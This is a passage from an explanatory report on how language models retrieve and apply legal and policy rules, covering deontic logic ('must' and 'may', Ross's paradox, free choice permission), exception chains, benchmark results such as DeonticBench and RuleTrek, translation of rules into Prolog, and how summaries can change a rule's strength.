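The benefit also depends on how the documents are structured. On 100 questions about US health-privacy rules, which Ju and Lee describe as flat in structure, BM25 alone found 94% of the necessary provisions and RefWalk found 99%. An organisation whose policies rarely refer to each other probably doesn't need a method like RefWalk.

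### CRAwLeR

A passage may also be hard to find because it makes sense only with the provision it cites. One Danish law provides that the state bears the costs of "the impartial consulting function according to section 163". A parent who asks whether the state pays for free advice for disabled children needs this sentence, but it doesn't mention children or free advice, which appear in section 163.

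In *CRAwLeR*, Jalocha and Michelsen (2026) collected 158 such questions from seven Danish laws and 300 from seven Polish ones. They had a language model write each question from a passage and the provisions it cites, then discarded every question for which either BM25 or the embedding model BGE-M3 ranked the right passage in its top ten. These two baselines therefore score zero by design, so any improvement over them will look large.

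The method they tested comes from the AI company Anthropic. A language model reads the whole law and writes a short note on how each passage fits into it, and the system adds the note to the passage before indexing. With these notes, BGE-M3 found the right passage in its top ten for 55% of the Danish questions and 59% of the Polish ones. BM25 found it for 39% and 47%. Jalocha and Michelsen checked 56 of the questions by hand and found that 10 were faulty.

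The quality of the notes mattered more than the quality of the search. Replacing the original note-writer with a smaller model from the same family lowered the results to 40% and 42%, while using a weaker embedding model made almost no difference.

There is no separate score for exceptions here either, but one failure involved an exception missing from a note. A Danish housing law has the municipality allocate vacant homes for the elderly, "except per § 55", and the question was about that exception. The note correctly described the waiting list and the order of allocation but omitted the exception, and the search missed the passage. The notes are meant to remedy incomplete passages, but because they are summaries, they can omit exceptions themselves.

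### When the model has the right rules

Better retrieval can fix only part of the problem. *StrucChunk* (2026), a paper on splitting legal documents, attributes about 40–50% of the errors in commercial legal research tools to failed retrieval.

Ju and Lee also gave a 35-billion-parameter model exactly the articles each question needed. With an ordinary prompt, the F1 for the claims in its answers rose only from 38 to 44. Some of the remaining gap may come from the scoring, which compares each answer with a single reference answer.

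Dahl and Martínez (2026), in *Bye-bye, Bluebook?*, ran a larger test of this kind with a stronger model. The *Bluebook* is the standard American manual of legal citation, with more than 500 pages of rules on abbreviations, punctuation and typefaces. The model received complete information about a source, such as a court case, and had to write the citation. Dahl and Martínez picked out the relevant rules for each type of task themselves, so a failed search could not have caused any errors.

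GPT-5.6 Sol got 42% of the citations right without the rules and 63% with them. The gain varied widely by type of source. Accuracy on legislative documents, such as committee reports, rose from 33% to 79%, while accuracy on statutes from electronic databases stayed at about 11%. Turning on the model's reasoning mode improved results only modestly further.

The test is only a rough proxy for following a policy. It involves no obligations towards anyone, and a single word in the wrong typeface counts as a failure, although that error is far less serious than wrongly refusing someone a refund. The model was also given 17,000 to 67,000 tokens of rules (a token is a word or part of one), so a shorter selection might have worked better. Still, these rules are explicit and public, and the model had them in its context. Vaguer rules with more exceptions are unlikely to be easier to apply.

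Dahl and Martínez limited the model to identifying the type of source and filling in a form with details such as the court and the year, and had an ordinary program apply the rules. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy to about 79%, and the best model, Claude Opus 5, reached 85.5%.

An airline could handle its refund rule the same way, with a program that checks the departure time and whether the flight was cancelled. This works only for conditions that a program can look up. A program that decides whether a company has "reason to consider" that its AI system breaks the law would be much harder to write.

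## Drawing the right conclusions from "must" and "may"

A reader who has the whole rule still has to work out what follows from it. Suppose the airline's manual says, "Agents must check the booking record before they refuse a refund," and an agent asks a chatbot whether they are allowed to open a passenger's record. The manual doesn't explicitly grant that permission, but the answer is yes, because a duty to do something implies permission to do it.

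Answering most questions about rules takes only a few inferences. "Must" implies "may", "not permitted" implies "must not", and "not required" implies "may refrain". But "may" never implies "must", and "not required" never implies "not allowed".

Logicians often justify these steps with possible worlds, or ways things could go, as *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang, 2024) explains. "You must do A" means that you do A in every possible world where everyone meets every requirement, and "you may do A" means that you do it in at least one of those worlds. If agents check the record in all of them, they check it in at least one, provided that it is possible to obey all the rules at once. The reverse doesn't hold, because something that happens in one of these worlds might not happen in the others.

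### Where logic and ordinary reading disagree

This account gives implausible results for "or". In standard deontic logic, "the agent must refund the ticket" implies "the agent must refund the ticket or close the claim", because in every world where the agent refunds the ticket, it does at least one of the two. Few people would accept that conclusion. This is called Ross's paradox, after Alf Ross, who showed in 1941 that a duty to post a letter would imply a duty to post it or burn it.

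*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) argues that its version of the example is not really a paradox, because the original duty gives no basis for the burning. That seems right as long as the reader still has the original rule. An agent who closes the claim satisfies the longer sentence but breaks the shorter one. The harm comes when a model includes only the longer sentence in its answer and the agent reads it as offering a choice.

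If a policy says that a supervisor may approve a refund or a voucher, people will conclude that the supervisor may approve a refund, but standard deontic logic does not support that conclusion. In the logic, the sentence means only that the supervisor approves a refund or a voucher in some permitted world, which would be true even if only vouchers were permitted. A model that kept strictly to this reading could not infer from the policy that a refund is allowed.

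This is the puzzle of free choice permission. The obvious solution is to add the missing inference to the logic, but Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, show what happens then:

1. A supervisor may approve a refund.
2. So a supervisor may approve a refund or delete the passenger's record.
3. So a supervisor may delete the passenger's record.

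Standard logic gives the second line and free choice gives the third. Together they turn any permission into a permission to do anything.

Governatori and Rotolo's solution depends on the difference between weak permission, where no rule forbids an act, and strong permission, where some rule explicitly allows it. In their systems, an explicit permission to do "A or B" gives explicit permission for each option that no rule forbids. But an explicit permission to do A does not create one to do "A or B", so the first step of the argument above does not follow.

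They also show why readers need free choice. Suppose a shop lets customers either exchange clothes that do not fit or keep them and get a partial refund, and customers who use the permission to exchange must return the original packaging. A reader who does not infer "may exchange" from "may exchange or get a refund" cannot derive the duty to return the packaging.

When readers take "may approve" to mean that the supervisor may also refuse, they draw what linguists call a scalar implicature. The speaker could have used the stronger word "must" but chose "may", so the listener concludes that "must" doesn't apply. Unlike a logical consequence, an implicature can be withdrawn without contradiction. For example, the manual could add that supervisors must approve a refund if the passenger was in hospital. If the search step misses that sentence, a model would wrongly answer that the supervisor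 is free to refuse.

The inferences from "must" to "may" and from "may" to "may refrain" cannot both be strict rules. If they were, "must" would imply "may refrain", which implies "not required", so every required act would also be not required.

### How models do on the basic inferences

Ozeki and colleagues wrote templates for 11 inferences about duties and permissions, had a language model fill them in, and corrected the results by hand. In each of the 640 problems, the model being tested has to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. Eight of the inferences also have an epistemic version, with words like "certain" and "possible", which adds 480 problems. The researchers tested five models from 2024.

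The table shows the percentage of correct answers on those eight inferences when the models answered problems about duties and permissions immediately, without examples.

| Inference | Valid? | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must → may | yes | 57 | 38 | 82 | 38 | 68 |
| Not permitted → not required | yes | 100 | 82 | 100 | 87 | 93 |
| Not permitted → must not | yes | 72 | 77 | 85 | 93 | 67 |
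| Not required → may refrain | yes | 97 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 93 |
| May refrain → not required | yes | 100 | 100 | 98 | 98 | 77 |
| May → must | no | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Not required → not permitted | no | 100 | 100 | 100 | 55 | 100 |
| May refrain → must refrain | no | 100 | 100 | 70 | 47 | 67 |

Four of the five models never turned a permission into a duty or the absence of a duty into a ban. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest open model, often did both, which is a good reason not to use a model of that size on a policy manual.

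The weak results for "not permitted → must not" are more surprising, and they depend on content. Each inference came in versions that agree with common sense, contradict it, or use made-up words. GPT-4o got every problem of this kind right when it agreed with common sense, but only 45% of those that contradict it. When Ozeki and colleagues asked it to reason step by step, it got none of those right. No ordinary reading of "not permitted" makes the wrong answers correct. Models could make the same mistake with company rules, which often forbid things that seem harmless or kind, such as refunding a passenger who missed a flight.

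The effect also appears across the benchmark. On the ten inferences that have all three versions, GPT-4o scored 94% on sensible content and 77% on content that contradicts common sense. The gap for the other models was between 3.5 and 11 points. (Ozeki and colleagues report that Phi-4 did better on the implausible problems, but their detailed results give 88% for the sensible ones and 77% for the implausible ones.)

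They also conclude that reasoning about duties is harder for models than reasoning about certainty, at least on this task. But the 640 problems include Ross's paradox and free choice, which have no epistemic counterpart in the benchmark. On the eight shared inferences, most of the difference disappears. GPT-4o scored 91% on duties and 94% on certainty, Llama 3.3 70B scored 92% on both, and GPT-4o mini did slightly better on duties. Only Phi-4 had a large gap, scoring 83% on duties and 92% on certainty.

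### Negation

A second task in the benchmark adds a premise about a particular person. GPT-4o made no mistakes when it only had to apply a duty, such as concluding that Mia must submit assignments because all first-year students must and she is one. It did worse with negation, accepting only 67% of inferences such as concluding from the same rule that Mia isn't a first-year student because she is not required to submit assignments.

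Models also tended to accept an invalid inference with negation. An example is that first-year students must submit assignments and Mia is not a first-year student, so she need not submit any. This is invalid because some other rule might require her to. Still, people who read a policy often assume that the conditions it lists are the only ones, so accepting the inference is not unreasonable.

Newer models can do much better. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on a classic psychology experiment in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. For "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", the right cards are "blood" and "no gloves". OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b got all 80 problems about duties and prohibitions right, and Qwen3 32B got 99%. All nine models did better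 on these than on arbitrary rules about letters and numbers.

The smaller gpt-oss-20b got 68%. It picked the card showing a possible breach 93% of the time when the rule was a prohibition, but only 48% of the time when it was a duty. Psychologists call this matching bias, a tendency to pick whatever the rule names, which is the breach in a prohibition but the compliant act in a duty. In a compliance check, a model with this bias would detect a forbidden refund more reliably than a failure to issue a required one.

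### Are the errors really errors?

The lowest scores in the table are for "must → may", the inference that the agent with the booking record needs. But in one of the problems, the premise is "You must take care of your health" and the hypothesis is "You can choose to take care of your health". GPT-4o rejected the inference, explaining that the premise makes this necessary while the hypothesis makes it optional. Its answer is better than the official one, because "can choose to" comes close to saying that you may also refrain.

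This explains some of the errors, but probably not all. "Can choose to" is one of five wordings for permission in the benchmark, along with "permitted", "allowed", "permissible" and "acceptable". If the five are equally common, "can choose to" appears in about a fifth of the problems, but GPT-4o rejected 43% of them. The other wordings also suggest an option, though less strongly.

Ozeki and colleagues call it inconsistent that models reject "must → may" but accept "not permitted → not required", because the two inferences are logically equivalent. They aren't equivalent, however, if "may" in the first means "permitted but not required" and "permitted" in the second has its plain meaning. English speakers do switch between these meanings. "You may leave" suggests that you can also choose to stay, while "You are not permitted to leave" simply denies permission. But GPT-4o accepted 92% of the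 inferences from certainty to possibility, which counts against this explanation because "possible" suggests "not certain" in much the same way.

The answer key also mixes two standards, following deontic logic for "must → may" but ordinary reading for Ross's paradox and free choice. Someone who applied deontic logic perfectly would therefore get 160 of the 640 problems wrong and score 75%, below GPT-4o's 84%.

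By the everyday standard, models should reject the inference in Ross's paradox, but GPT-4o did so only 40% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B only 10%. On free choice, two columns in the paper's detailed table seem to be swapped, because the table shows GPT-4o with a perfect score on a set of problems that includes one of its published errors. With the columns switched, GPT-4o accepted the step from "may do A or B" to "may do A" in 90% of cases. Llama 3.3 70B always accepted that step, and it also always accepted the step from "may do A" to "may do A or B". Together, these two steps lead from permission to approve a refund to permission to delete a passenger's record. Nobody has shown a model making that whole argument, but these results give no reason to think one couldn't.

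Giving the models one solved example of each inference raised GPT-4o's overall score to 97%. One example showed that a duty to mail a letter does not imply a duty to mail it or burn it. Ozeki and colleagues acknowledge that the model may simply have copied the pattern in the examples.

### Reasoning models

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers train them heavily on mathematics and similar problems. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, tested whether this helps with everyday inferences. Their 200 problems cover ten patterns, each with separate labels for formal validity and everyday acceptability. They compared four open reasoning models with three that lack this training. Each model could answer "yes", "no" or "undetermined".

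The reasoning models made no mistakes where the two labels agree. The table shows how often answers matched the everyday label on the three patterns about duties and permissions, where the labels disagree.

| Inference | Everyday label | Reasoning models (%) | Other models, step by step (%) | Other models, answering at once (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must A → must A or B | no | 12.5 | 50.0 | 3.3 |
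| May A or B → may A | yes | 36.3 | 80.0 | 95.0 |
| May A → may refrain from A | yes | 16.3 | 38.3 | 53.3 |

The reasoning models rejected the free choice inference, which almost every human reader would make. Training seems to be partly responsible, since two of the reasoning models share a base model with one of the other models and still gave more formal answers. But the other models accepted the inference in Ross's paradox nearly every time when they answered immediately, so a formal reading there doesn't depend on reasoning training.

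The scoring is also open to some doubt here. The models were asked whether statement B "follows from" statement A, which sounds like a question about logic, so a formal answer is defensible. The everyday labels come from the research literature and the judgement of annotators trained in logic, and Ozeki and colleagues say the labels still need checking against ordinary people's answers. One problem asks whether an athlete who is allowed to wear compression gear is also allowed not to. A Qwen model answered "undetermined", with the explanation that the answer is usually yes unless a rule forbids it. The benchmark scores this as wrong, but it may be the best of the three answers for an implicature that another rule could cancel.

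Ozeki and colleagues also tried telling the models to consider what people would naturally infer. They scored the answers from 1 (always formal) to −1 (always everyday). The instruction lowered gpt-oss-120b's score from 0.75 to about 0, and the scores of the OLMo and Qwen reasoning models from around 0.4 to −0.5. Much of the formal tendency therefore came from how the models interpreted the question. But even with the instruction, gpt-oss-120b gave the formal answer about half the time, which an ambiguous prompt can't explain.

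### Newer models and a possible remedy

Neither benchmark includes a closed reasoning model. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested several, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, along with 40 open models. They tested implicatures, such as inferring "not all" from "some" and "not both" from "or", and compared each model's answers with little or no reasoning to its answers with more.

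More reasoning weakened at least one of these two in 30 of the open models, and both in GPT-5. Under a rule that a passenger may have a refund or a voucher, a model that reads "or" this literally might leave open whether the passenger can have both.

In some models, the ordinary reading appears early in the reasoning and then disappears. When Kou and colleagues stopped Qwen3 8B's reasoning at different points and forced an answer, it read "some" as "not all" in 36% of the "some" problems with no reasoning, 52% after 128 tokens, and 1% by the end.

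With more reasoning, the ordinary reading of modal verbs became 12.5 points less common in GPT-5 and 26 points more common in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Claude result may be fragile, because the model's answers on "some" and "or" shifted in the opposite direction when the answer format changed. The current evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that reasoning makes models too literal about "may".

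Stating the intended reading may work better than hoping the model picks it. In *Same Formulas, Different Semantics*, Andrieu and Sileo (2026) built pairs of problems with identical premises and conclusions but different stated assumptions about possibility, so that the conclusion follows in one and not in the other. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 4.4% when it answered directly and 88.1% with its reasoning mode on. These are abstract logic problems rather than policies, but the results suggest that a reasoning model can follow a definition it is given.

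An airline could define "may" in the prompt as permission that leaves the person free to refuse unless another rule requires the act. It could also ask separately "Is the supervisor allowed to approve this refund?" and "Is the supervisor free to refuse it?" instead of asking whether one sentence follows from another. Each of these questions has a clear answer under the policy.

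## Applying a rule and its exceptions to a case

The refund rule has one exception, but many rules in laws and insurance policies have exceptions to their exceptions, in the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". To decide a case under such a rule, a reader has to work out which conditions hold and then which one prevails.

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested language models on an invented law of this kind, about spacecraft crews. Its rule on flight experience amounts to this:

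> Crew members must have at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt in every case.

Suppose a 62-year-old has 200 flight hours and no licence but meets the law's other requirements, such as a medical certificate. The age exemption makes this person eligible for a suborbital flight. It doesn't cover orbital flights, so the basic requirement applies and the person is ineligible for one. With 1,200 hours, they would be eligible for either kind of flight.

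Two other cases are easy to get wrong. A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence is eligible, because the exemption for experience does not depend on age. A 60-year-old with 999 hours and a licence qualifies for neither exemption but is still eligible for an orbital flight, because they meet the basic requirement.

### The same rule in defeasible deontic logic

The whole rule fits into one line of ordinary logic, where ∨ means "or". A crew member passes if this is true:

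(aged 60 or over ∧ ¬orbital) ∨ 1,000 hours ∨ (500 hours ∧ licence)

The line gives the right answer in every case, but anyone who adds another exception may have to rewrite it. It also no longer shows which rule overrode which. Defeasible logic keeps the rules separate and lists the priorities between them. Each rule's conclusion holds unless a stronger rule overrides it.

Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, use a version of this logic that also covers duties and permissions. A rule has a label, one or more conditions, a double arrow and a conclusion. The conclusion can carry [O] for an obligation, [F] for a prohibition or [P] for a permission. If "ready" means having the 500 hours and the licence, the spacecraft rule becomes:

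- r₁: crew ⇒ [O] ready
- r₂: crew, aged 60 or over ⇒ [P] ¬ready
- r₃: crew, aged 60 or over, orbital ⇒ [O] ready
- r₄: crew, 1,000 hours ⇒ [P] ¬ready
- Priorities: r₂ > r₁, r₃ > r₂, r₄ > r₁, r₄ > r₃

Here [P] ¬ready is permission to fly without the hours or the licence, which is what the exemptions give.

To prove a conclusion, one needs a rule that supports it and whose conditions hold. One must also show, for every rule supporting the opposite conclusion, either that its conditions do not hold or that an applicable stronger rule overrides it.

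For the 62-year-old with 200 hours on an orbital flight, r₁ and r₃ both support the duty to be ready. Rule r₂ applies against the duty, but r₃ overrides it, and r₄ does not apply because 200 hours are too few, so the duty stands. With 1,200 hours, r₄ also applies and overrides both r₁ and r₃, so the person is exempt.

The priorities matter as much as the rules. If someone leaves out r₄ > r₃, then r₃ and r₄ block each other for the 62-year-old with 1,200 hours on an orbital flight, and the logic can prove neither the duty nor the exemption. The result then depends on the surrounding software. A program that requires a proven exemption would reject this person, while one that requires a proven duty before rejecting anyone would accept them. The gap affects only older, experienced people on orbital flights, so a tester who tried the rules only on younger applicants would not notice it.

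### The exception-chain study

Simpson and colleagues wrote 68 cases under the spacecraft law. They gave each model the complete law and the facts of one case, and asked whether the applicant was eligible. The models didn't have to search for the exceptions, so any mistake came from applying the rules.

In March 2026, GPT-5.4 got all 68 cases right, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 62 and Claude Opus 4.6 got 61. All seven of Opus's mistakes were wrongful denials, including those of the 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and the 60-year-old with 999. The researchers then ran each of the seven cases ten more times, and Opus got none of the 70 repeats right, so taking the majority answer from several runs would not have helped.

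The 70 repeats cover only seven cases under a single invented law, and the exemption for experience caused most of the errors. They show that Opus consistently misread this rule, but not how often it would misread others.

The misreading also didn't last. When the researchers repeated the test in April, the model still named Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 cases right, while Sonnet 4.6 slipped from 62 to 60. Anthropic had announced no new version of either model, and Simpson and colleagues attribute the changes to silent updates. Sonnet's drop of two cases could be chance, but chance can hardly explain the change in Opus after 70 failures in a row. A fault in the test software is harder to rule out, since the researchers have already corrected one result and withdrawn another because of what they think were such faults. Whatever the cause, a company that measured its chatbot's accuracy in March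 would have had the wrong figure a few weeks later.

Before the change, they had also tried to correct Opus with a prompt that told it to evaluate each exemption independently and warned it about chains of exceptions. Wrongful denials fell from 7 to 4, but the model also approved 20 applicants it should have rejected, so its score dropped from 61 to 44. Some of them had 499 flight hours, one short of the minimum. Others had expired medical certificates or wanted to use the age exemption on an orbital mission. The instruction probably made the model too ready to find exemptions. GPT-5.4 got only one fewer case right with the same prompt.

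This result comes from a single prompt, and a planned comparison of three others had not taken place by July 2026. Still, it is a good reason to test any such instruction on people who should be refused as well as those who should be approved. Otherwise, an airline that tells its chatbot to watch for exceptions might see fewer complaints and not notice that it is paying refunds it doesn't owe.

All three authors are affiliated with Aethis, a company that develops a rule engine for such decisions and is piloting it with solicitors in UK immigration cases. The paper compares this engine with the language models and reports that the engine got a perfect score on 225 cases. That score doesn't measure the engine's quality, because the benchmark takes its correct answers from the same formal rules that the engine runs.

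A better test used 949 cases from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts of each case and the engine applied the rules. Together they got 94.8% right, compared with 91.8% for Sonnet alone and 92.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 alone. The researchers chose three of the nine tasks because they suited the engine, and the other six at random. On those six, the engine's lead over the two Claude models was not statistically significant.

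By April, the strongest models had almost caught up on the company's own cases too. Opus 4.7 got all 68 spacecraft cases right. The researchers then wrote 20 harder cases about construction insurance, and four model configurations got between 18 and 20 of them right. Three of the four made the same mistake. They correctly identified a £200 million project as qualifying for extended cover, but approved the claim without accounting for an earlier condition it had failed.

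### Exceptions among many rules

The spacecraft law is short, and every case depends on the same few provisions. In *RuleWeaver*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) hid five relevant rules in a pool of 200 and asked 11 models to answer a question about a long story. The rules began as simple sentences from contracts, government reports, how-to guides and book summaries. A language model then made each one more complicated in five steps. The last step could add an exception, a conflicting outcome or a condition that nothing may override. For example, a rule requiring consent to an assignment gained an exception for assignments to an affiliate.

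The best score for answer quality was about 54 out of 100. Models applied rules with exceptions correctly 34.6% of the time, the lowest rate of the six rule types, and rules with conflicts 42.7% of the time, the highest. Yu and colleagues conclude that models are especially weak on exceptions.

Their results by question type suggest nearly the opposite. Questions about how a special circumstance changes the outcome had the highest average score (43.5), and questions about which of several competing rules prevails had the lowest (28.4). Perhaps models apply a rule that mentions a conflict more easily than they settle a conflict between two rules. But each type has only 10 to 17 questions, so neither ranking is very reliable.

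The length of the reasoning had a clearer effect. Scores averaged 68 when the longest chain had two steps, 40 with three and 31 with four. Of the answers that cited all five of the right rules, 57% still mishandled an exception or a conflict. These figures may understate what current models can do, because the researchers turned off reasoning modes wherever they could. The rules are also more complicated than most real ones, averaging 71 words.

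In *RuleTrek*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on more realistic tasks. Each model could search and read a folder of rule documents and case files, and could run code. The 240 tasks cover taxation, procurement, cybersecurity, software policy, database administration and games. For each task, the researchers mapped the relevant rules as a graph whose links include exceptions, overrides and priorities.

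GPT-6.1-Sol did best, scoring 55.3 out of 100 when it had to find the rules itself and 60.4 when it received the finished graph, which contains the correct rules with all their exceptions and priorities. The score multiplies a right-or-wrong mark by a mark for the reasoning, so the share of correct answers is somewhat higher. The gain of about five points is surprisingly small, given that Yuan and colleagues trace 54.9% of the model's failures to choosing the wrong rules. But they classified each failure by its earliest decisive error, so many of these attempts would probably have failed later even with the right rules.

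A model can find the right exception and still misapply it, as happened in one of the game tasks. A protective ward shields a character from harm only the first time something triggers it. Qwen3.8-Flash found this rule but treated the ward as still active after its first use, which invalidated every later step. GPT-6.1-Sol kept track of the change. The same problem could arise with a refund policy that allows one free exception per customer.

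Average scores fell as the number of rules grew, from 76.5 on tasks with at most three rules to 23.6 on tasks with 14 or more. But GPT-6.1-Sol scored 86 on the tax tasks, which have about 12 rules on average, so the number of rules can't fully explain the scores. The main results don't include separate scores for exceptions.

### DeonticBench

A model can also translate the rules into a program that a computer runs, instead of applying them itself. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 6,232 tasks: 5,314 yes-or-no questions about US state housing law, 376 federal tax tasks, 300 calculations of airline baggage fees and 242 immigration appeals. The model always receives the relevant rules, which run to about 6,000 tokens for tax.

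In the direct condition, the model reads the rules and the facts and gives an answer. In the other conditions, it writes a program in Prolog, a language made up of facts and if-then rules, and the computer derives the answer. Some of the Prolog prompts included example programs.

The researchers report scores only for 251 hard tasks. The table gives the best score by any off-the-shelf model for each approach. For tasks that ask for an amount of money, the score is the percentage of correct answers. For yes-or-no tasks, it is the average of two F1 scores, one for each answer, and random guessing would score about 50.

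| Task | Hard tasks | Best direct score | Best score with Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of tax | 35 | 41.2 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 45.8 (GPT-5.2-Codex) |
| Baggage fee | 80 | 47.0 (GPT-5.2-Codex) | 95.5 (GPT-5.2-Codex) |
| Is a claim about tax correct? | 30 | 70.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 52.7 (Kimi K2) |
| Outcome of an immigration appeal | 28 | 71.5 (GPT-5.1) | 65.9 (GPT-5.1) |
| Question on housing law | 78 | 32.1 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 46.8 (GPT-5.1) |

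(The paper's abstract gives slightly lower best scores for tax amounts and housing, 44.4 and 46.6.)

The housing scores are below chance because of how Dou and colleagues chose the hard tasks. They had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each write two programs for every task, kept the tasks where at least one program failed, and removed ambiguous ones by hand. The low scores therefore don't mean models get most housing questions wrong. The selection also puts Prolog at a disadvantage, because it excludes tasks that every program got right, even if every direct answer was wrong.

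Only the lead for baggage fees is clearly larger than the margin of error, and it seems to come from the example programs. o3's programs got 18.5% of the fees right without the examples and 90.8% with them. All the baggage cases use the same airline's policy, so the examples presumably contained much of the translation already. On tax amounts, the examples lowered o3's score from 44.4 to 15.2. An already checked program for the same policy may help more than a model's general skill at writing programs.

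The researchers also sorted the errors in Prolog programs on tasks that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed every time. In housing, over 90% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule, which includes misreading who is eligible. In tax calculations, the most common error was a wrong fact, such as the taxpayer's filing status. Baggage errors were mostly numerical. More reasoning effort did not reliably help with tax amounts.

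Prolog programs crashed fairly often, while direct prompting nearly always produced an answer. An organisation can detect a crash and pass the case to a person, but most of the errors came from programs that ran normally and gave wrong answers.

The models in this test date from early 2026 or before, so the scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. The comparison of approaches should be less outdated.

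### Letting a solver apply the rules

Researchers have translated laws into programs since at least 1986, when Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues wrote the British Nationality Act in Prolog. The work is slow; Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal reports that an experienced person manages four or five pages a day. A language model could write the formal rules much faster, and a program called a solver could then work out what follows from them in each case.

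The solver gives the same answer every time it gets the same rules and facts, and anyone can trace which rule produced that answer. Opus overlooked an exemption, which the solver can't do if the exemption is in its rules. The solver also doesn't change when an AI company updates a model.

But Simpson and colleagues say that their engine guarantees only this last step. It doesn't guarantee that the search found all the relevant text or that the formal rules match it. The facts can also be wrong, and Prolog makes one such error easy to miss because it normally treats any condition it cannot prove as false. If a passenger's file doesn't mention that the airline cancelled the flight, the program treats the flight as not cancelled and refuses the refund.

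Horner and colleagues tested the translation step on the complaint-handling rules of an Australian telecoms code, comparing the models' output with 52 rules written by experts. The best systems reproduced 36 of the 52 in full, or 69%. The mismatches are partly differences of interpretation, since human experts also disagree with each other. In an earlier experiment, three experienced coders independently translated the same parts of Australia's Copyright Act, and only about 3% of their rules had the same meaning. After they agreed on a common vocabulary, the figure rose to between 26% and 53%.

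The models did better on deontic force. In the final experiments, every label for obligation, prohibition or permission was correct. An earlier version of the prompt had produced a rule that a supplier must close a complaint if the customer consents, although the code only permits this. The perfect score is based on only 22 short passages from one code, which was also the source of the prompt's examples.

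One of those examples seems to contain a similar error. The clause bans suppliers from disclosing personal information about a complaint unless disclosure is required to manage the complaint with the industry ombudsman, or the customer consents. The example translates the first exception as an obligation to disclose and the second as a permission. In both cases the clause itself only lifts the ban, although another rule may well require suppliers to cooperate with the ombudsman.

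The prompt also includes no instruction to state which rules take priority. In this example, the ban and the customer's consent lead to opposite conclusions, and the output doesn't specify which prevails. Someone has to add the priority afterwards, or the software has to assume that an exception always overrides a general rule. That assumption would work for the refund policy but not for the spacecraft law, where the age exemption is overridden on orbital flights.

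A translation can lose an exception for technical reasons. *LOGicalThought* (Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a model write a general rule, its exception and a statement that the exception overrides the rule, then deletes every line that the solver can't process. If the exception contains a typing error and the general rule doesn't, the remaining program applies the rule without its exception. The system reduces this risk by giving the program and a separate outline of the rules to a language model for the final answer, but it then loses the solver's guarantee. The system improved accuracy on questions about exceptions by up to 5.5%, less than on negation (10.2%) or implication (13.2%). A safer design would not run the program until someone had repaired the faulty line.

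Checking the program's answers helps, but a program can reach the right answer by applying the wrong rule. One DeonticBench question asks whether municipal courts are the first to hear eviction cases in Michigan. The expected answer is yes, but one of the two provisions supplied limits this role to districts where the district court is not operative. The reference program, at least in the abridged form that Dou and colleagues print, leaves out that condition. It passed their automatic check because it printed "yes", but it would print the same answer for a town with an operative district court.

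Careful translation is probably worth the effort for a policy that decides thousands of similar cases on facts a computer can look up. An expert should check each exception and priority against the text. For a document that someone consults once, a direct answer from a strong model is likely to be as good.

A mistranslated "may" is especially harmful in such a system. If a model translated "A supervisor may approve a refund in other cases" as an obligation to approve, the solver would apply that obligation to every late claim, and the airline would pay them all until somebody noticed. A chatbot that reads the policy afresh for each passenger might make this mistake only some of the time. The solver would also have enforced every permission that Mistral 7B mislabelled as an obligation in the university rules.

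Once someone finds such an error, a single correction fixes all future cases. But a tester who asks only whether the supervisor is allowed to approve a refund would miss the error, because the answer is yes under both the correct and the faulty rule. The tester also has to ask whether the supervisor is allowed to refuse one.

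## Summarising and restating rules without changing them

A passenger who asks an airline's chatbot about a refund usually gets a few sentences in everyday language instead of the policy itself. Those sentences can misstate the rule even if the search found every exception and the model reached the right decision.

Suppose the airline's manual also has a rule about complaints:

> Agents must report serious complaints to a supervisor within two working days, unless the passenger has withdrawn the complaint.

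A manager asks a model for a shorter version, then an even shorter one, then a friendlier one. The results might be:

1. Agents must report complaints to a supervisor within two days.
2. Complaints must be reported within two days.
3. Complaints should be reported promptly.

Each version is easier to read than the one before, but all three change the rule. The first omits "serious", "working" and the exception, so agents have to report every complaint, even a withdrawn one, and may have to do it over a weekend. The second leaves out who reports to whom, so a passenger could read it as a deadline for making a complaint. The third turns the duty into a recommendation and has no deadline.

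Qualifiers are the easiest words to cut because the sentence is still grammatical without them. Writers can save a few more words by using the passive and leaving out who the rule applies to. They also change modal verbs for style, since "must" can sound stern and repeating it can sound clumsy.

Some documents give ordinary verbs a defined strength. The *Allergic Rhinitis and Its Impact on Asthma (ARIA)‐EAACI Guidelines*, which cover nasal treatments for allergies such as hay fever, use "we recommend" for strong recommendations and "we suggest" for conditional ones. A summary that switches between the two verbs to avoid repetition changes the strength of the advice.

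A model that later reads the summary can't be expected to restore the rule's original strength, because in tests by Park and colleagues, weaker verbs also led models to find fewer obligations.

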